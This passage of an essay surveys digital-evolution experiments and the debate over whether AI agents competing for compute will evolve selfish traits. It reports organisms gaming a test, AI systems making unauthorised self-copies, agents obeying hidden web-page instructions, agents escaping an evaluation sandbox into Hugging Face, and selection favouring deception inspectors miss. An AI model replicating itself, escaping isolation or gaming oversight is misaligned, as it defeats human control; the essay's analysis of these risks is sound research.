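| An owner | Share of its machines that run the new type | −0.04 | +0.54 | +0.50 |

In the first row, selection among agents accounts for the whole change, because the new type left more copies and every copy was the same type as its parent. In the second row, A could lose because copies inherit their parent's code but can have a different owner. A's agents produced 15 of the 20 agents in the next period, but seven of those 15 worked for B.

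The third row treats the owners as parents. The owner that started with more new agents lost machines, so selection among owners worked slightly against the new type. The new type still spread because both owners changed which agents they ran.

If A had kept the files secret, the new type could have spread only on A's machines. When an owner runs only one type and never shares it, the owner and the type succeed or fail together, so we cannot tell from the covariances which one is being selected. To separate them, we would have to compare different types under one owner and the same type under different owners.

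Agents are the unit of selection only if the first comparison makes the larger difference. Types must differ in how many copies the same owner runs, and those differences must persist when an agent is copied or moves to another owner. An agent that wins customers only because of its owner's reputation would lose that advantage under another owner. Owners must also replace agents faster than the owners themselves grow or go out of business. If they rarely change agents, the types that spread will mostly be those that happen to belong to successful owners.

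Agents can evolve without making any of these decisions, just as horses evolve under breeding although people choose the parents. But as long as owners control copying, the traits that spread will be those that lead owners to run more copies.

A cell could leave descendants in other multicells only if its own multicell reproduced, which is why defectors eventually died out. But an agent type that several owners run can survive any one owner's failure. Selection among owners is therefore weaker against agents that harm their owners than selection among multicells was against defecting cells.

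Tierra and Avida contain no owners. The experimenter sets the rules for processor time, memory and rewards but does not compete under them. Ray had the same processor time whether a program spread or died out, and he could change the slicer or stop a run without giving a rival an advantage. Where owners do compete, one who removes a profitable but troublesome agent may lose machines to another who keeps it.

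## How replicators arise and where their evolution levels off

Ray wrote Tierra's first organism by hand, and most experiments in Avida also start with a program that someone wrote. Researchers have since found replicators that nobody wrote, so choosing not to write any may not be enough to avoid digital evolution. It is harder to establish whether replicators' evolution has a limit, partly because there are several ways to measure evolution. In Tierra, it stalled when programs reached their minimum size. If evolution always stalled, these early results would show roughly how far it could go.

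### Replicators found by chance

Researchers wrote Avida's ancestors by hand because they assumed that chance would never produce a self-replicating program. A typical hand-written replicator has 15 instructions. Avida's language has 26 different instructions, so there are 26¹⁵, or about 1.7 × 10²¹, possible programs of that length. If only one of them could reproduce, a thousand processors each testing a million programs per second would need about 50,000 years to try them all.

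But much shorter replicators exist. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (2017), C G, LaBar and colleagues tested all 209 billion eight-instruction programs and found 914 that could reproduce, or one in 228 million. None of the 8 billion seven-instruction programs could, and earlier searches had ruled out lengths of five and six.

Replicators are more common among longer programs, probably because a longer program has more ways to arrange the instructions it needs to copy itself. Its other instructions can be almost anything. In *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016) found 75 replicators in a random sample of a billion programs of 15 instructions, or about one in 13 million.

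Avida's language makes the search easier, because it has one instruction that allocates memory for an offspring, one that copies and one that divides. Every one of the 914 programs contains all three. C G and colleagues also calculated how much of a program chance has to get right:

8 − log₂₆ 914 ≈ 5.9

Finding an eight-instruction replicator by chance is as unlikely as guessing 5.9 specific instructions correctly. In a language that needed ten instructions to do what Avida's copy instruction does, a random program would need many more correct instructions to replicate.

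### Two designs with different futures

Nearly all of these replicators use one of two designs, called hc and fg after the abbreviations of instructions they contain. An Avida program copies itself with one pointer marking where to read and another marking where to write, and the two have to be one genome length apart. An hc program moves the writing pointer into place with a single jump. An fg program moves both pointers by running through its copy loop about 15 times before it starts copying properly.

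Suppose that the loop has L instructions, of which V are copy instructions. By LaBar and colleagues' calculation, the most efficient programs of 15 instructions then reproduce in

hc: 15 − L + 15L/V steps

fg: 15 − L + 15L/V + 15L steps

With a loop of four instructions, two of which copy, this comes to 41 steps for hc and 101 for fg.

The slower fg replicators were better at evolving new abilities than the faster hc replicators. In the 2016 experiments, each replicator founded ten populations, which evolved for 10,000 generations with rewards for the nine logic functions. Seven of the 12 fg replicators evolved at least one function in all ten populations, while 36 of the 62 hc replicators never evolved any. When the researchers first selected for fast copying alone for 1,000 generations, the number of hc replicators whose descendants evolved a function fell from 26 to seven, but the fg replicators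 did about as well as before. Genomes could not grow in these experiments, and the hc programs had used their spare instructions to copy faster, which left few for building anything else.

C G and colleagues let genomes grow and did not find this trade-off. Among their eight-instruction replicators, the fittest were of the fg type, and these also evolved longer genomes and more functions. The hc type rarely, if ever, evolved a function. A replicator that is fast when it first appears may therefore have good or poor prospects, depending on details such as whether its genome can grow.

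The researchers then put ten copies of each of the 914 replicators into one population and ran this competition 200 times. In 131 of the runs, the most common genotype at the end descended from one of three fg programs, which were the fittest at the start. The fastest replicator is therefore likely to found the later population if replicators arise often. If they arise rarely, the first one has no competitors, and evolution starts from its design, whatever that is.

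### Soups of random programs

In the Avida searches, the researchers tested whether each program could reproduce. Replicators can also appear in a running system without a search. In 1953, Nils Aall Barricelli experimented with numbers that copied themselves along a row of memory cells, according to Ashford and colleagues. The rules made single numbers reproduce, but undesigned groups of numbers also formed and reproduced as units. John Koza later found self-replicating programs in the language Lisp by random search, according to Cotler and colleagues. *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (Greenbaum and Pargellis, 2017) describes Amoeba, a system modelled on Tierra but filled with random instructions instead of an ancestor, and without Tierra's write protection.

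The best-known recent example is a soup of random programs that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues studied in *Computational Life* (2024). Each program starts as a string of 64 random bytes in BFF, a very small programming language in which most byte values do nothing. The system repeatedly picks two programs at random, joins them into a 128-byte string, runs it, and cuts it in half again, without scoring or rewarding any program. BFF has instructions that copy a single byte from one place in the string to another, but none that copies a whole program.

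Replicators nevertheless took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40 percent of 1,000 runs. They also arose in soups of Forth, an older programming language, and of machine code for the Z80 processor. None took over in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, so some languages are much less favourable to replicators than others.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that interaction between programs is an effective way to find replicators. Two years later, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that included two of the original researchers, offered a simpler explanation in *BFF*. They point out that the earlier work could detect replicators only after the replicators had taken over, when the soup had become so repetitive that it compressed to a much smaller size. The team wrote a test that detects a single replicator. It makes a program copy itself over random data five times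 in a row, in several separate chains, and checks how many bytes have stayed the same.

With this test they could compare the soup with a search that simply generates random programs:

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Interacting programs in a soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions a soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
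| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Replicators appeared in the soup about six times faster than among completely random bytes, but the best random recipe produced them about 53 times faster than the soup did. The value 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so a program that starts with its reading and writing positions 64 bytes apart can copy itself to exactly the right place in its partner.

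These recipes relied on knowledge of the language that was not built into the soup. Knierim and colleagues also tried changing only one byte in 200 at each step, instead of generating whole new programs. With the best recipe, this method found a replicator after 1.9 million programs, fewer than the soup took. With all byte values equally likely, it took 950 million, 190 times as many as the soup. Random search is therefore faster only if someone has already worked out which bytes are useful. In the soup, the interactions themselves shifted the proportions of bytes in a helpful direction.

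A replicator spreads by overwriting other programs, so it cannot spread in a search that treats each program separately. The researchers also ran soups in which they cancelled any interaction that combined copied pieces beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, sometimes a little later, but did not take over. When the researchers cancelled all copying, so that programs could change each other's bytes only by adding or subtracting, 40 percent of runs still produced a replicator within 50 million rounds.

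### Copying and calculating in 32 bytes

The replicators in the original soup only copied themselves. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) asked whether random bytes could evolve into programs that both reproduce and solve problems. They used 524,288 programs of 32 bytes in Z80 machine code, divided into 32 groups called niches. Each niche had its own formula to calculate, such as n² + n. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the harder formulas require loops of repeated addition.

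Before two programs interact, the system tests the first one on three random inputs. Its chance of going on to interact is

1 − 0.3 × k/512 if it passes, where k is the average number of steps it used

0.3 if it fails

Passing the test only gives a program more chances to overwrite a partner. It does not make the program run faster, as a reward in Avida does, and a program that solves its task but cannot copy itself leaves no offspring.

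Replication and problem-solving evolved together in these populations, though not smoothly. The first successful replicators repeated a pair of instructions 16 times, with each pair copying two bytes. They filled all 32 bytes and left no space for calculation, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later, they were replaced by replicators that used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. A complete replicator of this kind needs only four bytes. The number of solved tasks then recovered and kept growing.

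The shorter replicator also survives mutation better. If a mutation changes one of a program's 32 bytes at random, it hits one of the four that do the copying only one time in eight. In the older type, every byte is part of the copying code. The shorter type therefore took over even when the researchers removed the tasks, though more slowly.

When the researchers disabled LDIR and its close relatives, except for one that copies a single byte, programs evolved a loop around that instruction. The example they tested was 11 bytes long. Programs of this type consistently took over when tasks were rewarded, but without tasks the change was still incomplete after ten million rounds. Rewarding useful work can therefore change how programs reproduce, even when copying isn't rewarded.

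Some programs also evolved to behave differently in the test, as Ofria's organisms did. The system puts the input for the task in one of the processor's registers, and this register is always zero during an interaction. A minority of programs checked the register and halted early if it was not zero, so they used fewer steps in the test without interrupting their reproduction. This behavior became more common as the researchers increased the penalty for using more steps.

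Programs solved hard tasks only when they could move between niches. In the standard setting, a program's partner came from the whole population 5 percent of the time and otherwise from its neighbors. When the niches were completely separate, programs solved only the formulas without squares or higher powers. When half of all partners came from the whole population, programs again did badly on the harder formulas. The researchers also ran each task separately with the entire population, so that 32 times as many programs worked on it. At the end of these runs, at most 15 of the 32 tasks had a solution, all of them easy. A graded reward for nearly right answers did not help.

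The easier tasks acted as stepping stones, as the simpler logic functions did for EQU in Avida. The researchers had not put the tasks in order. Training the population along a route that successful lineages had often taken, which began with 2n and continued with n² + n, worked much better than training it on the more obvious sequence of n, n² and n³. Barricelli had similarly found that evolution in his worlds soon stopped if the same rules applied everywhere, but lasted longer if different areas had different rules.

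Populations that had to evolve their own way of reproducing solved fewer of the harder tasks than populations in a control experiment, where the system copied programs exactly and left all 32 bytes free for calculation. The populations with evolved replication reached their solutions by more varied routes, but this did not help them solve more tasks. Cicala and colleagues think program length also limits which tasks the programs can solve.

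### Tierra's long runs

A fixed set of tasks and a fixed program length will eventually stop any of these populations from improving, whereas open-ended evolution keeps producing new adaptations. Ray thought Tierra's evolution was open-ended because its organisms adapted to each other as well as to the machine. Each new way of exploiting a neighbour changes what succeeds, which leads to further adaptations, so he expected increases in complexity and diversity to lead to further increases.

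Ray's longest well-studied runs lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions. He gave organisms processor time in proportion to their size, and let them search up to 10,000 instructions away for a template so that large programs could work. Organisms of 80 to 90 instructions dominated for the first 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions, depending on the run. Then, within one or two million instructions, populations changed to sizes of about 400 to 800, and Ray never saw them leave this range. Within it, one or two sizes dominated for long periods, with chaotic intervals between them. He compared the pattern to punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species change little for most of their history and then change quickly.

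Although these runs executed many instructions, they were short in real time. At the speed of Ray's laptop, 2.86 billion instructions take about ten days. A population that had stayed the same for a billion instructions could still change abruptly, so the lack of another jump before a run ended is weak evidence that a longer run would not have produced one.

New kinds of organism kept appearing. A run of 526 million instructions produced organisms of 366 different sizes, 93 of which reached a population of at least five. A run nearly five times as long produced 1,180 sizes, 367 of which reached that population. But mutation produces new sizes whether or not they are useful, so counting them cannot show that adaptation continues.

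### Telling adaptation from luck

Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard proposed a better test in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998). They give each component of a system, such as a genotype, a counter that rises for as long as the component persists, and they call the total the component's evolutionary activity. A useful genotype tends to last and so reach a high count.

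A useless genotype can also last a long time by luck. To find out how much activity luck can produce, the researchers run a "shadow" of the system. It has the same rates of birth, death and mutation, but the organisms that reproduce or die are picked at random. A genotype counts as a significant innovation only when its activity exceeds what is normal in the shadow.

Bedau and colleagues then sort systems into three classes. In the first, activity is no greater than chance would produce. In the second, adaptations keep appearing, but they replace earlier ones and total activity stays within a limit. In the third, total activity grows without any sign of a limit. They applied this to Echo, John Holland's computer model of an ecosystem, and to the fossil record of the past half-billion years. They placed the fossil record in the third class and every Echo run in one of the first two.

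Software can pass the test. In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that Geb, a simulated world of competing agents controlled by neural networks, belonged to the third class. But any such result covers a finite run, so it can show that activity is still growing, not that it will keep growing forever. The statistics also measure how long components last rather than how complicated they are, so a system could in principle pass by producing an endless series of equally simple organisms.

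### Complexity as information about the environment

The strongest argument that digital organisms must become more complex comes from Avida. Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, define a genome's complexity as the amount of information it holds about the environment in which it evolved. They estimate this from how freely each instruction can change without harm. If a genome has ℓ instructions and H(i) is the variability, or entropy, at position i, then its complexity is

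C = ℓ − Σ H(i)

The language in this experiment had 28 instructions. If N of them work equally well at a position, its entropy H(i) is log₂₈ N, and the position adds 1 − H(i) to the complexity. A position therefore adds 1 if only one instruction works, about 0.52 if five work, and nothing if all 28 work.

Complexity in this sense can rise while the genome's length stays the same. The researchers kept genomes at 100 instructions and compared two organisms from the same run, 203 generations apart. In that time, the lineage had acquired a new piece of working code. A more exact version of the formula, which accounts for interactions between positions, gave a complexity of 49.4 for the earlier organism and 55.0 for the later one, meaning that almost six more instructions' worth of the genome mattered. This calculation groups mutations that improved the organism with those that did no harm, and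 leaving out the beneficial ones reduces the increase to 3.0.

Adami and colleagues argue that such increases are unavoidable in a large population that has adapted to a constant environment and settled down. Selection removes mutations that destroy useful information, because they make their carriers less fit, while mutations that add useful information make their carriers fitter and can spread. Complexity can therefore stay the same or rise, but not fall. The researchers compare selection to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that creates order by letting only certain molecules through a door.

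The researchers list several ways this can fail. Simple environments produce only simple genomes. When the environment changes, information about the old one becomes useless and organisms lose it. Sexual reproduction can let harmful mutations accumulate, and in a small population every organism may acquire one at the same time. The argument also assumes that an organism's fitness depends only on its own genome, which is untrue when there are parasites.

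Even when all the conditions hold, the argument does not imply open-ended evolution. A genome of 100 instructions cannot have a complexity above 100. Longer genomes would raise this limit, but a constant environment contains a limited amount of useful information. Once an organism performs every function that the experimenter chose in advance to reward, including EQU, it can gain little except by copying itself faster.

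### More complex organisms in Tierra?

Russell Standish measured complexity in Tierra in a similar way for *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2003), by estimating how many different genomes would produce the same behaviour. In a run that favoured no particular size, organisms grew longer but not more complex, so most of the added code must have been free to change without affecting what the organism did. Ray's jump from 80 instructions to several hundred is therefore weaker evidence of progress, although Standish measured a different run.

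The result is compatible with that of Adami and colleagues. Tierra doesn't reward calculations, so its environment contains little besides other organisms for a genome to store information about. Those organisms keep changing, which can make the stored information useless.

Ray tried to provide a richer environment by running Tierra on a network of computers, as he had planned since the mid-1990s. The processor time available on each machine varied with what its users were doing, so an organism could benefit from checking conditions on other machines and moving. *Evolution of Differentiated Multi-threaded Digital Organisms* (1998), by Ray and Joseph Hart, describes experiments with this system, called Network Tierra. They wrote an ancestor with two kinds of "cell", processes that ran different parts of the same genome. One kind gathered information about other machines, and the other handled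 reproduction.

Ray hoped that evolution would preserve this division of labour and then add more types of cell, as happened when animals diversified in the Cambrian period. It preserved the division and changed the code for sensing and moving, but the number of cell types did not increase. Evolution could maintain and adjust complicated code that people had written, as it had adjusted the copy loop in the original Tierra, but it did not extend the design.

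### When a language model writes the variants

All of these systems depend on blind changes, either random mutations or programs accidentally overwriting each other. A blind change to one instruction can improve a loop, but is very unlikely to produce a new working part. If this is why evolution levels off, a better source of variants should help.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the variants for Core War, a game in which programs called warriors try to crash each other in a shared memory. They gave the model, GPT-4.1 mini, a short manual for the game's language and told it to write a new warrior or improve an existing one. They then tested the warriors in battles and kept the best one from each of many behavioural types, defined by how much memory a warrior used and how many processes it started. The search did significantly worse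 without this variety.

Selection contributed much more than the model's own knowledge. A warrior that the model wrote without any selection beat only 1.7 percent of 294 human-written warriors on average, and a set of eight attempts beat 22 percent between them. Separate 1,000-step searches, one against each human warrior, produced specialists that together beat 89 percent and beat or tied with 96 percent. But each specialist was good mainly against the opponent it had evolved to beat, and on average it beat or tied with only 28 percent.

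To produce more general warriors, the researchers kept adding opponents. They started with one human warrior and evolved a second program to beat it, then a third to beat both, and so on. The method is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The researchers ran the process 96 times with different starting warriors and tested the winners of each round against 317 human-written programs that had not been used in the selection.

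Over the rounds, the average winner could beat or tie with a growing share of these programs. One of the best warriors beat 80 percent of them. Facing more predecessors also made a warrior less likely to win by a trick that an older program could counter. When each new warrior had to beat up to ten predecessors instead of one, there were 77 percent fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

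The 96 lineages also became more alike in their results against human warriors, although their code did not. This tendency was weak and visible only in the average over many runs. Kumar and colleagues compare it to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. Within each lineage, behaviour changed less with each round. According to the researchers' fitted curve, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

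Part of this slowdown comes from the design of the experiment. If a warrior faces all its predecessors, the newest one is half of the opposition in the second round but only a tenth in the tenth, so each round changes the problem less than the last. The convergence between separate lineages is more informative, because their behaviour became more alike but their code did not. If the model had kept writing the same program, the code should have converged too, so the game probably favours one general way of playing.

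Better variants clearly allow some evolution where random mutation often fails. Random errors destroyed the hand-written programs in VENUS, and most earlier attempts to evolve warriors with random changes worked only in memories much smaller than the 8,000 cells Kumar and colleagues used. But they did not run their own system with random mutation for comparison, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from the language model. In preliminary tests, larger models did not do significantly better than GPT-4.1 mini, which suggests that the quality of the variants was not the main limit.

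## The argument from digital organisms to AI agents competing for compute

Some researchers expect AI agents to compete for compute much as digital organisms competed for processor time, with bad results for people.

The best-known version of this argument is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Hendrycks applies Lewontin's three conditions to AI development and concludes that it will meet all of them. He argues that competition between companies and between countries may weaken safety measures, leaving "more 'natural' forces to select the surviving AI agents". He expects these forces to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others. Such behaviour need not be intentional, and a lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in the same sense.

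If we call an agent and its descendants a line, the argument about compute runs as follows:

1. People, and perhaps agents themselves, copy AI agents.
2. The copies inherit differences.
3. Those differences affect how much compute a line obtains.
4. Nobody reliably removes lines that gain compute without serving their owners.
5. Traits that win compute therefore spread, including exploitative ones.

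The main critics, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions don't specify who does the selecting. They accept that selection works in software. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls it "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures".

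Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, revived the argument in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*. The paper separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Most of the disagreement is about which of these describes AI agents now and in the near future.

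### Copying agents

An agent consists of a model's weights and the software around them, such as its instructions, tools and stored notes. Companies start new copies whenever demand rises, so the first premise is true in the ordinary sense. Digital organisms, however, copied themselves. If agents can also copy themselves, their owners have less control over which lineages grow.

There is now evidence that AI systems can replicate themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite one study in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to, and another in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies of themselves. They add that evolution did not produce this ability. Hintze asked nine leading models to write a genome for a self-replicating language model, describing only what the surrounding system would do with the genome. Five wrote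 a working genome whose offspring also replicated.

Copying the files is only part of reproduction, since the copy also needs a machine to run on. Tierra's ancestor took up 50 bytes. A model with 27 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes, about a billion times as much. It also needs expensive processors. Hintze therefore doubts that a current model could spread unnoticed, though advances in hardware and algorithms could make this possible.

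An agent that uses a company's model over the internet can multiply more easily, by copying its instructions and notes to another account without copying the weights. But the company can see the new copy's requests and refuse them.

### Differences that people or models design

Exact copies of a weight file provide no variation, as Hintze's experiments showed. Boudry and Friederich ask where the mutations would come from, and complain that Hendrycks gives no clear answer. Deliberate changes are a much more likely source than copying errors, because users write new instructions, companies train models further, and models increasingly help to design their successors. Hendrycks mentions all of these. He counts even imitation as inheritance, because a new version only needs to resemble earlier ones.

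When engineers design the variation, though, the process is less like biological evolution. Godfrey-Smith treats populations as more or less Darwinian, depending on factors such as how accurately they copy and how gradually fitness changes from one variant to the next. Boudry and Friederich use this framework to argue that selection explains less about AI because engineers make large changes with foresight. Engineers also borrow from competitors, which mixes lines of descent. If every company adopts a useful technique, the line that introduced it loses that advantage.

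Borrowing changes the unit of selection but doesn't end selection. In Hendrycks's example, Microsoft's Edge browser now uses the same underlying technology as its rival, Google's Chrome, so the technology has spread further than Google's product. A behavior that wins compute for agents could spread between companies in the same way, even if no company's agents displaced the others.

Selection still matters when the programs' designer has foresight. When a language model wrote programs for Core War, selection contributed far more to their success than the model's knowledge did. Kumar and colleagues expect similar arms races as more systems based on language models meet each other in the real world.

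Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, works out what selection does when programs design their successors. The model places programs on an endlessly branching tree, because a redesigned program almost never turns back into an earlier one. Suppose that program m designs program n with probability Q_nm, and that people give m's descendants an amount of compute f_m, which is m's fitness. If y_n(t) is the abundance of program n in generation t, then

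y_n(t + 1) = Σ Q_nm · f_m · y_m(t)

where the sum runs over all programs m. People control f, but Q depends only on the programs.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but the successors it designs and all their descendants have a fitness of only 1. Program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

| Generation | Size of A's line | Size of B's line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
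| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |

A does better at first, but B's line soon overtakes it. Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor its lineage exponent. This is the geometric mean, over the generations, of the average fitness of the line's members, and it is 1 for A and 2 for B. A company that compares only A's and B's current performance would therefore misjudge which line will dominate.

Average fitness does not have to rise in this model, and can even fall towards zero, because good programs may design bad successors. But if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, fitness approaches the highest value that any line can reach. Exact copying ended adaptation in Hintze's populations because nothing else supplied new variants, but in Harris's model it preserves good designs while other programs keep producing new ones.

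How fast this would happen depends on which part of an agent varies. Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. When Hintze had a small model teach its offspring from scratch, one generation took about two days, which would allow only about 15,000 generations in 80 years. Editing an agent's instructions takes seconds, so instructions could evolve much faster, but only within what the underlying model can do.

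### What wins compute today

An organism in Avida that computed a rewarded function automatically received more processor time. AI agents have no such direct connection between their behavior and the compute they receive. Selection acts on AI in at least three places, each with its own criterion.

| Place | What varies | What makes a variant succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights | Better scores on the training tasks |
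| Development | Designs, data and training methods | Better results in the developer's tests |
| The market | The models and agents on sale | Customers who keep using and paying for them |

None of these criteria directly rewards an agent for staying in existence. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2026) infers that current methods do not produce survival drives by default. Animals had to stay alive to reproduce, so all their abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. Developers can keep a language model that does nothing to preserve itself. Language models can still behave as if they wanted to survive, because they learn from text written by people who want to survive. But Drexler considers this behaviour easier to change than a drive around which everything else evolved.

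Drexler also denies that this makes AI safe. Selection favours systems that people perceive as valuable, and systems that please people can still harm them. He compares this with social media, where software that maximises the time people spend on a site has produced addiction and polarisation without having any goals of its own.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, goes further and says that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. This is true of a single conversation, which normally leaves the weights unchanged, but it is too strong over several versions. Hendrycks points out that an AI can win users by being useful or by only appearing useful. If customers prefer a model that makes its work look better than it is, the developer earns more from that model and has a reason to train the next one to do the same. The tendency then spreads, even though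 no copy of the model gains anything from a particular deception.

Compute enters this process through money. Suppose that each copy of an agent earns R per day and costs C per day to run, and that its owner withdraws a share s of the earnings. For every copy running today, the line can pay for

(1 − s) · R / C

copies tomorrow. If a copy earns $12 and costs $10, the line can grow by 20 percent a day when the owner withdraws nothing, but not at all when the owner withdraws a sixth. Even a profitable line therefore grows only if its owner reinvests. Growth also tends to end itself, because more copies offering the same service drive down its price, much as organisms in Avida used up the resource for a popular function.

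An agent that controlled its own money could choose to reinvest everything. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes hypothetical agents that pay for their own existence and pass on better tools and strategies to thousands of descendants. This is speculation, but some agents already control cryptocurrency wallets, and one public experiment lets such agents breed new ones autonomously. A wallet lets an agent buy compute, but it doesn't show that the agent can earn more than it costs to run, as a growing line of agents would need to do.

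### Breeders with imperfect control

Boudry and Friederich mainly object to the fourth premise. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some variants leave more copies than others, including dog breeding. But the claim that selection produces selfishness comes from cases in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

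Dogs evolved under strong selection, and many breeds became docile because people killed aggressive animals or did not let them breed. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard, AI is domesticated, since people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, because people also breed fighting dogs and may develop AI for war. Still, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry maintains that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, not simply on the fact that AI evolves.

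Müller and his co-authors reply that AI differs crucially from dogs because animal breeders mostly selected traits that had no effect on their ability to control the animals, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which may make a system better at deceiving them. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of their paper, adds that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

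A calculation supports part of this claim. Suppose that exploitative lines grow by 10 percent per period when nobody interferes, and that inspectors remove half of the easily detected agents each period but only 5 percent of those that are hard to detect. The easily detected group then shrinks by 45 percent per period (1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55), while the hard-to-detect group grows by 4.5 percent (1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045).

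| Period | Easily detected agents | Hard-to-detect agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| 10 | 3 | 16 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 816 | 816 |

(The totals use unrounded numbers.) After ten periods, the inspections have left a growing population that they can hardly detect, even though they seem to have worked.

But control does not have to be perfect to succeed. If g is a line's growth factor without interference and d is the share of its agents that inspectors remove in each period, the line shrinks whenever

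g · (1 − d) < 1

If every line grows by 10 percent, removing just over 9 percent of each is enough to offset the growth. The danger comes from lines that inspectors almost never detect and from lines that grow too fast for even good inspections to offset.

Whether such lines would arise is a separate question. Boudry and Friederich consider an agent that understands how people select AI and hides its selfishness to survive. They object that this explanation is circular, since an agent must already be selfish to want to hide its selfishness. But Ofria's organisms had no motives and still evolved to get past his test, so concealment can evolve without an earlier wish to conceal.

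Boudry and Friederich's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that deception can evolve gradually only if it increases over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Ofria did notice, because replication rates rose, and his third method worked. But he could accurately measure what he wanted to prevent, and he had nothing to gain from letting it continue. Owners of AI agents may have no accurate measure of deception, and they may gain from letting it continue.

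People may not know what an agent does when they are not testing it. Müller and his co-authors argue that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders also knew nothing about genetics. That is a fair answer for traits that appear regularly, like aggression in dogs, but a weaker one for a failure that occurs once in a million tasks, because many copies of an agent will perform a million tasks long before a tester can check them.

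Owners may also profit from the behaviour, and one who stops it may lose machines to a competitor who does not. Boudry and Friederich argue that ruthless competition need not produce dangerous products, and cite aviation and nuclear energy as comparisons. Airlines have good reason to avoid crashes because passengers, insurers and regulators notice them. The comparison works for harms that fall on customers or that everyone can see, but less well for an agent that slightly overstates its results or harms people who never dealt with its owner.

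### Choosing agents by an objective score

Harris's model gives one reason to distrust people's judgment about which AIs should get compute. If an AI's fitness is the sum of its real usefulness and its ability to deceive those people, evolution increases both. Harris suggests allocating compute by performance on a well-defined computational task, where persuading people brings no benefit.

This would help, but an objective score is not enough, because Ofria's organisms got past a test that was also objective. The score has to measure what an agent does in use, as Ofria's final method did.

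Harris shows that if the possible harm has no limit, even a good score can fail to prevent catastrophic outcomes when fitness reaches its maximum. For example, if the share of harmful programs halves in every generation while the damage each one does quadruples, harmful programs all but disappear, yet the average damage across all programs doubles every generation.

### Access controls that Tierra lacked

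Owners can also restrict what agents are able to reach, so they do not have to rely on inspection. Tierra's 45-instruction parasite could exist only because every organism could run its neighbours' code. Ordinary operating systems isolate programs from each other, and cloud companies require an account and a means of payment before providing compute. Hintze's organisms had no network access and could not read each other's files, so they could reproduce only in the way the experiment allowed.

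These controls are less effective for agents than for ordinary programs, partly because agents act on what they read. If a web page contains hidden instructions, an agent that visits it may follow them and use its owner's compute for someone else's purposes. The hyperparasite in Tierra captured processors in a similar way, by getting parasites to execute its code.

Agents can also break through the controls. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation calculated their scores. The incident is therefore evidence that isolation can fail, but not that agents seek compute to multiply.

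Boudry and Friederich agree that agents copying themselves without supervision could be a grave danger. They add that intelligent agents might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would still not be blind. But planning would not necessarily remove the danger. In Harris's model, the programs design all their successors, and the lineages whose designs attract the most compute over the long run still take over.

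Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeding and open ecosystems until it can be measured. They propose assessing both what a model can do and whether the whole system around it can evolve. The five premises suggest what to measure: who can start a copy, what the copy inherits, whether its earnings pay for more copies, and how often inspectors find and remove a harmful lineage.

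The two sides are closer on policy than on theory. Müller and his co-authors want absolute, centralised human control over AI reproduction, and argue that society should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry thinks such precaution fails to account for the benefits people lose when they restrict a technology, and cites opposition to nuclear power as an example. Yet he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He mainly disputes that uncontrolled evolution is close.

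Complete central control would be hard to achieve in any case. Developers have published the weights of many capable models, and anyone with suitable hardware can copy and modify them. People would still control the reproduction of these models, but they would be thousands of breeders with different aims.

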